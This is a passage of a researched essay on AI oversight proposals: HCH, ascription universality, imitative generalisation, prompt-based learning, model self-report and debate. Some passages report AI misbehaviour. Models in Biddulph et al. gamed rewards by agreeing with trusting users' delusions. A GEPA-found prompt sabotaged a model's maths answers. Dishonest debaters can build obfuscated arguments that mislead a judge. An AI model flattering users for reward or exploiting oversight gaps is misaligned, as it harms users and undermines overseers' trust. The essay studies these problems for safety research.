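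Christiano chose this method partly because there is a mathematical argument for why it should tend to work. But he doesn't think the tree could rely on that argument. Finding it might be much harder than finding f, a readable version might be much longer than f, and he expects many good methods to have no clean argument. The tree would have to learn from f's record that f works. It could easily learn that the number in the corner is a good forecast. It would be harder to learn what the other rows refer to and whether to believe them.

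Christiano's solution is again a bridging hypothesis. Suppose people guess what each row means, and the limits on the table then match facts they already know. This match and the good forecasts could be separate coincidences, or the world could tend to resemble the table with the largest determinant, which would explain both. Bayesians often give simpler explanations a higher starting probability, for example by halving it for every extra bit needed to write the explanation down. If the separate explanations took 40 and 30 bits, 70 in total, and the joint one took 50, the joint one would start out 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. If the joint one took 75 bits, the separate explanations would start out 32 times as probable.

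There is an argument for the arithmetic, but nobody knows whether the lengths would come out as hoped, with the joint explanation shorter in just those cases where people would trust the table after careful thought. Christiano calls the discussion speculative and notes that he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply here.

**A reasoner that designs another.** Sometimes f invents a new method g and uses it with little testing, so there is no track record to learn from. Christiano thinks the tree can handle this in stages. If it already knows what f knows, it also knows why f expects g to work, and it can use that knowledge to try to understand g. He is tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about methods that simply work. But the argument assumes the tree has already understood f, so it doesn't help if f is the kind of method in the previous case.

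The tree still doesn't have to explain every intuition it uses. Christiano allows it to trust an intuition based on its track record, as long as people can check everything that follows from the intuition against that same record. His example is linear regression, which probably knows nothing its user doesn't. The tree does have to explain an intuition when the process behind it also supports conclusions that nobody can check. The record might then fit "this process is right" and "this process is right only when someone can check" equally well, and the tree would need some other reason to prefer the first.

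### Ramanujan's insight

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results and could not say where many of them came from. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asks whether a question tree could be better informed than an AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did.

Zhu quotes a story about a puzzle in which a street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He explained that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

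Checking a solution is easy. The totals match when

x² = n(n + 1) / 2

which in this range happens only for n = 288 and x = 204, with 20,706 on each side. A tree could find this by trying each of the 451 possible values of n, without any insight. But it would not discover that way that the fraction

1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

contains every solution. Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one, starting with the first, has the form (2n + 1)/2x, so 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. Once someone suggests this fraction, other people can prove that it works.

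Zhu accepts that reasoning in words can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. He doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them. As far as he knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in the same style. He thinks universality requires reproducing these intuitions, but says he may be wrong about that.

The tree may not have to come up with the insight from nothing, because in Christiano's practical version it can examine the AI. But a proof still isn't enough. Ramanujan knew which approach would work before he had an answer, and a proof that it worked on one puzzle doesn't show which approach to try on the next. The tree could trust his next guess because his earlier ones were nearly always right, but then it would be relying on his intuition without having the knowledge behind it.

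Dai thinks the tree would have to work out how and why the AI succeeds, then reason the same way. He finds this plausible but sees no reason to expect it to take little computation. The AI's methods might be tangled and opaque, and understanding them might take new theory, such as an account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The computation required could grow faster than in proportion to the original computation, or even faster than any fixed power of it. It would then exceed Christiano's limit of kn, even if the tree always succeeded in the end.

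Dai also raises a problem that would remain even if understanding were easy. Training changes a network in many small steps, so an overseer who understood everything the network did throughout would in effect be programming it by hand, and writing the program directly would probably be more efficient. Training is most useful when it finds something before anyone understands it. Another commenter suggested a weaker rule, under which the tree rejects any computation that can't be understood within its budget. That would be safer, but it would also reject the intuitions that were hardest to put into words.

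### How much of a network researchers can explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculations a trained network performs. Its results give some idea of how much effort reverse-engineering a network takes at present.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32, according to 4o4 AI's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*. The digit-reading network that one person could run by hand in under two months has almost 2,500 times as many parameters as that 32-parameter network. ARC was aiming for an unusually complete understanding, and other researchers have explained useful parts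 of far larger networks. But ascription universality is also demanding, because the tree can't miss anything important that the network knows.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. A network stores its weights in large tables, and they rewrote each table as a sum of these pieces. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, but two lists of 1,000 numbers are enough to specify one piece. They chose the pieces so that the model would need only a few for any one input. To test this, they switched off the pieces that seemed unnecessary, including in the combinations most likely to disrupt the model's output, and checked that it still behaved much as before.

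Many of the pieces had a recognisable function. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model chooses between words such as "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. This is encouraging for a question tree, because each piece is small and most answers need few of them. However, they distinguish between knowing which pieces influenced an answer and knowing what calculation those pieces carried out together, and they have not yet explained the calculation.

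Researchers can also explain only some of a model's answers. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one answer. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), these graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that researchers analyse, and a complete description of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. If a thousand people each read one feature description a minute for eight hours a day, they would take nearly six years to read a billion. A tree could divide up that reading, as it could the storekeeper's list of parts, but its members would still have to work out how the features combine.

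In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can't objectively verify, compare or combine such explanations without a formal framework. They propose one that scores an explanation on how closely it matches the network's behaviour and how simple it is. A tree would need a similar framework, since each member sees only one piece and has to trust that the pieces fit together.

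These findings describe current methods, and better ones may take less effort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that explanations are often incomplete and can scale poorly, but calls these problems "not fundamental barriers". In its example, researchers find a part of a model that retrieves facts about Paris. That part may matter, but they often can't tell whether other parts do the same job.

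Some researchers now aim for less than full understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's shift to methods it can test on specific safety problems in today's models. One influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. An overseer could learn something valuable from the answer without knowing most of what the model knows.

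Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text, and has found internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. People could read and discuss these translations, which could give a question tree much of what it lacks. But the translator is also a product of training, so the tree would be relying on one learned skill to put the knowledge behind another into words. Its members would need a way to check the translations beyond reading more of them.

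## How could a tree of humans learn from millions of examples?

A neural network learns by changing its weights after it makes mistakes. In the small invented network that people ran by hand, neuron A had the value 4, and the output was 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, because neuron B's value of 0 added nothing. Suppose the correct answer was 2. The squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1. For each weight, training works out how quickly the error would change if that weight changed slightly. For the weight of 0.5, the rate is

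2 × (3 − 2) × 4 = 8

Training then moves the weight by a small fraction of this rate, say a hundredth, in the direction that reduces the error, so 0.5 becomes 0.42. The same calculation continues back through neuron A and changes the weights on its inputs from 2 to 1.97 and from −1 to −1.01. With these changes and similar ones to the constants, the output falls from 3 to about 2.61. Neuron B's weights stay the same because B did not affect the answer.

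This method, backpropagation, solves credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a system were responsible for a result. It takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, even with billions of weights.

Iterated amplification has no obvious way to learn from feedback. The model X learns to imitate the tree's answers, but the human H stays the same. If a customer sends back a bad translation, the basic procedure has no step that uses the complaint.

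### Tracing a mistake through the tree

In the 2018 discussion of translation, Wei Dai asked what would replace this kind of training in a tree of questions. William Saunders suggested giving the tree a store of background knowledge and the task of updating it after feedback. Dai replied that someone would still have to find which part of a huge tree had caused a bad answer.

He imagined a sentence with two possible meanings. One large branch of the tree judges how likely the first meaning is, and another judges the second. If the tree chooses the wrong meaning, the mistake could be anywhere in either branch. A programmer debugging translation software can look at what each part produces and use their feeling for the language to find where it stops making sense, but people who read only fragments can't do that.

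Saunders proposed passing corrections down from the top of the tree, the one place where the right answer is known. Suppose a tree translates "The bank was steep" as if "bank" meant a lender. The person at the top had been told that this meaning was 60% plausible and that the side of a river was 40% plausible. Once they learn the right answer, they know the first figure was too high, so they tell whoever supplied it. That person had relied on two replies, that "bank" usually means a lender and that a lender can be steep because its charges can be. The first reply is true, so they pass the correction to whoever gave the second.

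Each person handles one correction, so Saunders expected the whole process to take about as much work as answering the original question. He also wondered whether people might do better than backpropagation, because they understand what each step is for.

Dai pointed out that the replies may all be correct and the mistake may lie in how someone combined them. Saunders proposed writing down the methods for combining replies too, so that people look them up and corrections can change them. Dai also pointed out that when a step only manipulates symbols, many different changes to the replies could have produced the right result. Backpropagation deals with this by changing everything a little and trying again, but an answer in words often can't be changed a little. If any of 20 yes-or-no replies could be wrong, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to try. Saunders hoped that people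 would understand the steps well enough to rule out most of these combinations.

Distillation makes tracing harder still, because the mistake may be in a shortcut that X learned and the tree never used.

### A database of experience

Christiano didn't expect to correct the tree in this way. He preferred to add each failure to a growing database, or to a short summary of that database, and rely on whatever procedure the tree uses to make decisions from that record. Given unlimited computation, he wanted the tree to make fewer errors than an ordinary learning system, so that it wouldn't need to copy how such a system recovers from errors.

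In Saunders's example, the tree controls a robot and doesn't know that a vase is breakable. Someone looks up "vase" in the database and finds nothing, and the robot breaks the vase. The tree then works out that it would have acted differently if it had known that vases break, and adds that fact to the database. Next time, the same person looks up "vase" and the robot handles the vase more carefully.

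The example works because the missing knowledge is one short fact and it is obvious where to file it. Saunders and Dai were less sure what would happen in general. If the database keeps everything, people have to find what is relevant to each decision. A tree that checked a million experiences for each of a million small questions would need 10¹² checks. A summary would be quicker to read, but whoever wrote it would have to know what to leave out.

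The tree may also lack a concept. Linguists call what a remark suggests without stating it an implicature. For example, "some of the children left" suggests that not all of them did. Dai asked how a tree whose members lacked this concept would learn it from a set of bad translations. It would apparently have to do original research in linguistics. If it could do that, it could presumably do science in general. No hard task could then count against the proposal, because its defenders could always say that the tree would invent whatever it needed.

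Christiano didn't want to rely on that. He replied that an ordinary learning system improves at translation without doing scientific research, so the tree should use the same mechanism. That mechanism is usually a search for settings that give good results. Christiano had called searching for trees this way "scary business" because it brings back the ordinary problems of machine learning. The search could select a tree that scores well for reasons nobody understands.

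He thought that people should be careful with trial and error but couldn't avoid it entirely. His example was a random circuit of 20 logic gates inside a sealed box. People can choose the inputs and see the outputs. If there are 20 inputs and each gate combines two earlier signals in one of 16 ways, there are about 10⁷⁶ ways to connect the gates, although many of them behave identically. Experiments can narrow these down, but someone connected the gates at random, so there is no reasoning behind the design to discover. People eventually have to guess a circuit and test it.

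In Dai's example, a network can learn to predict some property of molecules from measurements. Members of a tree would have to know quantum mechanics, or invent it, before they could split the question into steps of a simulation. Those steps could be much harder for X to learn than the property itself. Just writing down the exact state of 50 two-state particles can take 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁵.

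Christiano puts no limit on the size of the imaginary full tree, so that tree could do the simulation. But a real tree relies on X for the subquestions and, as with linguistics, it gets stuck if X can't learn to answer them. Christiano answered that the tree doesn't have to use quantum mechanics. It should find whatever pattern the network finds, even if that pattern is a rule that predicts well for no visible reason. People would then need an argument that using the rule is safe. He worried most about rules that pursue goals of their own, but thought that any such rule would have to contain some structure that people could look for.

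Dai asked why people shouldn't train a separate network on the measurements and let the tree consult it. Christiano agreed that this could happen, though he thought other arrangements were more natural. Either way, he said, the tree would probably have to reproduce or check most of the thinking that the network does implicitly.

### Learning in the form of written lessons

In 2020 Christiano proposed a way for people to learn from more data than they could read. Beth Barnes, who worked with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The method searches for a set of written lessons, z, that people find plausible and that would have led them to the right answers on past questions. People then use z to answer new questions.

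If x is a question in the training data and y is its correct answer, the search looks for the z that makes this total as large as possible:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how probable people consider the lessons z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is how probable they would consider the answer y if they took the lessons as true. The sum covers every example. In Bayesian terms, the z with the highest total is the most probable explanation of the data, as judged by people.

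Nobody has to read all the data, because each judgment concerns one example or one version of z. Barnes describes four steps:

1. People rate the plausibility of many candidate lessons, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
2. People judge how likely particular answers are, given some lessons, and a model learns to predict those judgments.
3. A computer uses the two models to search for the best z, and people supply more judgments as the search moves into new territory.
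4. People use the winning z to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model learns to answer the rest in the same way.

In Barnes's example, people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs by breed. Every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". People would find that rule much less plausible than one about the dog.

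Here is how the totals might come out for 100 photographs of huskies and greyhounds, with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 2. The rules about dogs and snow each give the correct breed a probability of 95% in every photograph:

| Lesson | Prior probability | Prior score | Fit to the photographs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −6.6 | −7.4 | −14.0 |
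| A picture with white pixels at the bottom shows a husky | 1 in 100,000 | −16.6 | −7.4 | −24.0 |
| Nobody can tell the two breeds apart | 1 in 10 | −3.3 | −100.0 | −103.3 |

The lesson about fluffy dogs scores ten bits higher than the one about white pixels, which makes it about a thousand times as probable. It also gives the right answer for a husky on grass.

The prior gives only limited protection, because white pixels are easier to recognise than a wolfish look. If the snow rule gave the correct breed a probability of 99% and the fluffy rule only 90%, their totals would be −18.1 and −21.8, and the snow rule would score higher. The search would then have to find a better candidate, such as "Huskies look like wolves, and whoever took these photographs found them on snow." That lesson could fit the data as well as the snow rule, and people would know to ignore the lack of snow when they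 saw a husky on grass.

In Christiano's scheme, people have to use the lessons to reach the right answers, so the lessons must contribute to those answers. Training a model to explain its answers and penalising suspicious-sounding explanations may sound simpler, but it wouldn't force the explanations to match the model's actual reasoning.

The final model can still make rare mistakes. One commenter imagined a model that learns from 10,000 human answers, then answers 100,000 new questions, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a disastrous answer to any question. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method ensures good answers only on average. He regarded rare failures as a separate problem, which people can work on only once they can tell good answers from bad ones.

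### What the lessons might look like

Christiano himself raised two serious problems. Searching for z could be much harder than training an ordinary network, because a computer can't improve a sentence through small adjustments, as it can a weight. And people who only read the lessons might do worse than people who had practised on the data for years, and worse still than a network. Barnes points out that it's harder to teach someone to recognise dog breeds by describing them than by showing them some dogs, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts also learned from examples.

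To get beyond what one person can absorb, Christiano suggested making z as large as a library and having a tree of people and models find the relevant passages. A model could produce each passage on request, so nobody would have to write out the whole library. He doubted that plain text would work at that size and preferred descriptions that refer to slightly simpler ones, and so on down to something a person can read.

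A library's plausibility is hard to judge in pieces, because any two lessons may contradict each other or seem suspicious only when read together. The people in the tree might need to judge only whether a small change makes the library more or less plausible, but they would still have to find every passage the change affects.

In Christiano's example, nobody speaks both Klingon and English. A commenter suggested a similar method for this case, in which two debaters would each write a complete dictionary and a judge would decide which one helped more with a randomly chosen passage. Christiano replied that most knowledge of a language doesn't fit in a dictionary, and that someone using a Spanish dictionary is a mediocre translator. He would rather train a model to answer questions about meaning, and judge it by how well its answers help to predict the next word. He thought his proposal might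 work passably here, even with very rough judgments of plausibility.

Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network and a set of labels, such as "Neuron 327 detects dogs' ears." A blind person could use the labels to identify a husky, whereas written instructions would have to take them through the picture pixel by pixel. The labels could be wrong, for instance if someone labelled a snow detector as a husky detector. People could catch that mistake if they saw that the neuron responded to snow and ignored ears, tails and fur. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what individual neurons respond to, learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by using it.

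People using a labelled network no longer need to put all of its perception into words, but they rely on the parts they haven't explained, as they did when they ran a Go network by hand.

### How long would the lessons be?

A rough calculation indicates how long the lessons would be. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and each stores two bits of useful information, for a total of two billion bits. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of each word from what came before. The lessons would therefore need about two billion characters. At 5.7 characters a word, including the space, that is about 350 million words, or 3,500 long novels.

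One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about eight years to read the examples. A thousand people could finish in three days. If each person could read only ten words at a time, as Christiano's safer limit requires, the examples would have to be split into 35 million messages.

The true length could be much shorter, because many parameters may store nothing useful for the task and the lessons can leave out whatever people already know. It could be longer, because the calculation assumes that English can express what the network has learned as efficiently as ordinary facts. A radiologist's sense of abnormal tissue may depend on thousands of weights that mean nothing on their own, and people couldn't look those up one line at a time the way they could look up items in the storekeeper's list. The largest networks also have hundreds of times as many parameters as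 this one.

Christiano later wrote in a comment that he expected z to be about as large as the network's parameters. He mainly worried that a z good enough to compete with the network might have to look a lot like the weights.

The lessons that AI systems currently write for themselves are far shorter. The method in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) produces texts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The longest is about 60,000 words, so the estimate for a billion parameters is nearly 6,000 times as long.

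### Testing lessons in words against lessons in weights

Researchers can teach a language model a task by adjusting its weights, or by keeping the weights fixed and improving its prompt, the text it reads before each task. Comparing the two methods gives a partial test of Christiano's idea.

The test also shows why the formula needs the plausibility term. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer searching only for the prompt that makes the right answer most likely tends to find unintelligible strings. It treats the search as a Bayesian problem with a prior over prompts, and gets prompts that are both effective and readable. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses a formula very close to Christiano's, which adds a score for how well a prompt explains the examples to a score for how probable its wording is under a language model. Using this to refine existing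 prompts raised average accuracy on 24 small tasks from 60.0% to 63.2%. However, a language model's prior favours fluent sentences, which can be false, so Christiano's version needs people to judge whether the lessons are true.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested GEPA, the best-known method for learning in words, on systems made up of several prompted steps. The system tries a few tasks. A language model then reads the record of what each step did, along with the score and any error messages, and rewrites one step's instructions. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA keeps it for further rounds. It also keeps prompts that each do best on different tasks, so that it doesn't get stuck refining one idea.

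GEPA is a working form of credit assignment in language, and it resembles what Saunders had in mind. But it avoids the hardest part of Dai's question, which is how to choose the step to change. It goes through the steps in turn and uses a score to check whether each change helped. That is practical for a system with a handful of steps, but a tree with a billion questions would need a way to choose among them.

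Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that tries each question several times and adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model with eight billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task, and GEPA had between about 1,800 and 7,100. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Before learning | GRPO (weights) | GEPA (words) |
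|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
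| **Average** | **45.2** | **48.9** | **54.9** |

Written instructions led to better results than updating the weights on five of the six tasks. The exception was competition maths, where an instruction may have less to add. But reinforcement learning often uses hundreds of thousands of attempts, so these figures are better evidence that instructions improve results quickly than that they improve them more in the end.

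The lessons are mostly sensible advice. For HotpotQA, the optimised prompt tells the model to search for what the first document left out. If that document gives the population of one parish but the question is about the whole region, for instance, the next search should name the region. The model could already do this and needed only a reminder. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also helped a different model, raising the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by nine points.

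A readable prompt can still work for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to find a prompt that would make a model fail. The prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's score on the competition maths fell from 76% to 10%. The model now mostly ended its replies with the words "final answer" instead of the answer itself, which someone reading the prompt would not have predicted.

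### A fairer comparison in mathematics

In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, a model attempts each of 100 maths problems five times. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the model summarises the attempts, explains what made the difference, and adds, edits or deletes entries in a list of lessons. It goes through the problems three times, which costs about $18 in total.

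The team tested this on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters that could also run code. The lessons raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 80.0% to 82.7%, and on the 2025 AIME from 67.9% to 73.3%. With or without the lessons, it scored higher on both tests than several models with 32 billion parameters whose weights other researchers had trained for $10,000 or more.

A better comparison uses models of the same size that started with similar scores:

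| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, before learning | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3, with written lessons | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, before learning | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5, after the AFM method changed its weights | 66.7% | 59.8% |

Written lessons raised accuracy by about four to six points for about $4, which was very good value. Training the weights raised it far more, by about 37 points.

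The lessons came from experience. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without attempting the problems, its scores fell slightly, to 79.8% and 67.3%. When it attempted the problems but never saw the correct answers, it scored 80.7% and 68.9%, so most of the improvement depended on knowing which attempts had succeeded. On a set of web-search questions, the lessons lowered the score of QwQ-32B, another model of the smaller size, from 27.5% to 25.5%.

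### Using both at once

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between rewriting a model's prompts with GEPA and training its weights. They write that prompts alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. On a hard version of HoVer, the model scored 10.6% with only the evolved prompts, 11.6% with only the trained weights, and 21.2% with both. In mathematics, almost all the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. They think this was partly because the model they used for mathematics was poor at following instructions.

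Written feedback helped most at the start of training. In one task, the model had to find a path between two points in a diagram, and at first it almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone made little progress for about 250 steps, because a score of zero doesn't show what to change. The method that combined it with written feedback started to improve after about 50 steps, because the feedback showed where a proposed path had gone wrong.

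Tiwari and colleagues also tried moving the lessons from the prompt into the weights by simple distillation, but the results levelled off below those of the combined method. On HoVer, about half of what the model had learned was in text that anyone could read, so a tree of people could use it. To use the other half, they would have to trust the weights.

Written lessons also let people see what a model has learned and remove the parts they don't want. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues tried this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), using tasks where a model could get a high score by misbehaving. In one, it scored higher by agreeing with the delusions of trusting users but giving good advice to sceptical ones. GEPA's prompts described this policy explicitly, with instructions to check how the user had treated earlier advice. Models that learned the same behaviour through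 changes to their weights described it less reliably in their reasoning. Deleting those instructions from the prompts usually reduced the misbehaviour and kept the useful advice, although other parts of the prompt sometimes encouraged the misbehaviour indirectly.

But in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as high a reward as training the weights did. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. They narrowed the gap by showing GEPA examples of how a model with trained weights behaved. Biederman and Shiffrar learned to describe the bumps on chicks in the same way. Biddulph and colleagues expect better methods to narrow the gap further.

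In all these experiments, a language model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text read the lessons. A sentence such as "Look for what the first document left out" helps the model partly because it can recognise what is missing. The results therefore don't show how well people would do with the same lessons, especially in a field where they have no experience.

### Can a model describe what training taught it?

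Writing the lessons would be much easier if a trained network could report them. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. No example gave the city's real name or mentioned its country. When they later asked the model what City 50337 was, it could answer that it was Paris and say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt.

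The researchers used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each, and compared them only with cities at least 2,000 km away so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. In other tests, models trained only on individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write down the function and calculate its inverse. The training never included questions of this kind.

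Putting up to 200 of the same examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason step by step, worked less well on every task than training on them. This could be a problem for a tree that looks up a few records at a time, but people in a tree can reason step by step, and can normally locate a city with three distances and a globe.

The models were also unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned to state some of the functions, and results were worst when smaller models had to learn something complicated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so current models may do better still. But the models only had to report very short things, such as "Paris", "70% heads" or "divide by three and round down". The experiments don't show that a model can describe a skill that would take a book to explain.

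Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about something closer to a judgment. They trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices, then asked how much weight they gave each one. Morris and colleagues had asked people similar questions about choosing homes. The models reported their weights accurately, and further training on such reports made them more accurate. The improvement partly carried over to complex decisions the models had not been trained to make.

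The researchers could check these reports because they had chosen the weights themselves. For a skill that nobody designed, people could test a report by following it and seeing whether they reached the model's answers. That would work if the report listed only a handful of weights. If it ran to millions of words, they would need the tree to follow it, and if the tree gave a wrong answer, they would again face Dai's original question of which part caused the error.

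## Are there correct judgments with no justification short enough to check?

An AI may judge correctly even though nobody can produce a justification that a person has time to check. There are three possible explanations, and people often mix them up:

- **No short justification exists.** Computers have worked out by brute force the result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In some of these positions one side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves to do it. Nobody knows a short reason why they are won, and there may not be one.
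- **A short justification exists but is hard to find.** The number RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is not prime. Two factors would prove this to anyone who can multiply, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them.
- **The judgment rests only on a record.** French speakers know that *plage* (beach) is feminine, although most nouns ending in *-age* are masculine. A dictionary confirms it, but only by reporting what people say.

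### Winning positions on a very large board

To study how chess gets harder as it grows, complexity theorists use an n × n board and add pieces to match. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can win this generalised chess is EXP-complete, meaning that the problem is in EXP and every problem in EXP can be translated into it. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Both results are for rules that allow extremely long games. The chess result omits the fifty-move rule, and the Go result uses the basic ko rule, which forbids only immediate repetition.

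Because EXP contains problems that are not in P, no method can settle all these positions in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. But a problem that is hard to solve can still have solutions that are easy to check. The class NP consists of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

The obvious certificate for a won position is a full strategy, with an answer to every move the opponent might make. Suppose White claims a forced checkmate in five moves and Black has 30 legal replies each time. Black replies four times before the checkmate, so the strategy must cover 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play. For a checkmate in ten moves, it must cover 30⁹, or about 20 trillion.

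A cleverer certificate might be much shorter, such as a proof that Black can never stop a certain pawn. If every won position in generalised chess had a short certificate, NP would equal EXP. Few complexity theorists expect the two to be equal, but nobody has ruled it out. Theorists have proved that some problems lack short certificates, but the proof doesn't cover generalised chess or Go.

Other games have short certificates that are hard to find. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) mention the board game Settlers of Catan in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel to Garey and Johnson*. Deciding whether the player about to move can win on that turn is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. But a player who finds the winning turn can play it, and everyone at the table can see that it works.

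### Letting a judge check one path

Debate is a method for supervising AI that is meant to avoid the need to read the whole tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue by taking turns making short statements. A person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information.

In a debate about a chess position, one debater claims that White can force checkmate in ten moves and plays White, while the other plays Black. The judge watches one game of at most 19 moves, ten by White and nine by Black, instead of checking 20 trillion possible lines, and only has to recognise checkmate. If both sides play perfectly, White gives checkmate within ten moves exactly when the claim is true.

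With perfect debaters, a judge limited to problems in P can decide every problem in PSPACE this way. Generalised chess may need more, because a single game can last for exponentially many moves, making even one path too long for the judge to follow. Barnes and Christiano describe an extension called cross-examination in *Debate update*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater for the opponent to question later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so liars have to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting themselves. This extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, and NEXP includes everything in EXP.

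The corresponding hope for questions in ordinary language is the "Ideal Debate" hypothesis, which says that every question has a debate tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. Each statement in the tree is supported by smaller statements and the claim that these imply it. To verify a leaf, the judge must be very confident that it is true, so thinking it 80% likely isn't enough.

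HCH needs more than this, because the people in it have to find the tree themselves, with little time to form the new concepts that would help. In a debate, a skilled debater supplies the tree. A possible reply is that HCH could try very many ways of splitting each problem. A tree in which everyone asks two questions has about 10³⁰ members after 99 levels, and it wouldn't have to think the way one person does.

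Several of these claims depend on assumptions that nobody has proved:

| Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Some won positions in generalised chess have no short certificate | NP is not equal to EXP |
| No efficient method finds every winning turn in Catan | P is not equal to NP |
| Nobody can efficiently factor numbers like RSA-2048 | Factoring is hard |
| A judge in P can decide all of PSPACE through debate | None, but the debaters have unlimited computing power |

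Such assumptions can be wrong. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) cites many people's failed attempts to solve NP-complete problems efficiently as one reason to believe that P is not equal to NP, but adds that this is not mathematical evidence. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

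Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that, because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake neither can find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example is a debate over whether the number RSA-2048 has smaller factors. The honest debater says it does, and cites a test that can show this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which for every X could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof behind the test contains a mistake somewhere.

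Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge might accept that someone would have found a mistake in the proof by now. They worry more about cases where a sound argument and a flawed one look alike. Their recipe for such a flawed argument is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. With ten independent subclaims, all ten would be true for a wrong answer only once in 1,024 attempts. On average about five would be false, but the honest debater may not know which ones.

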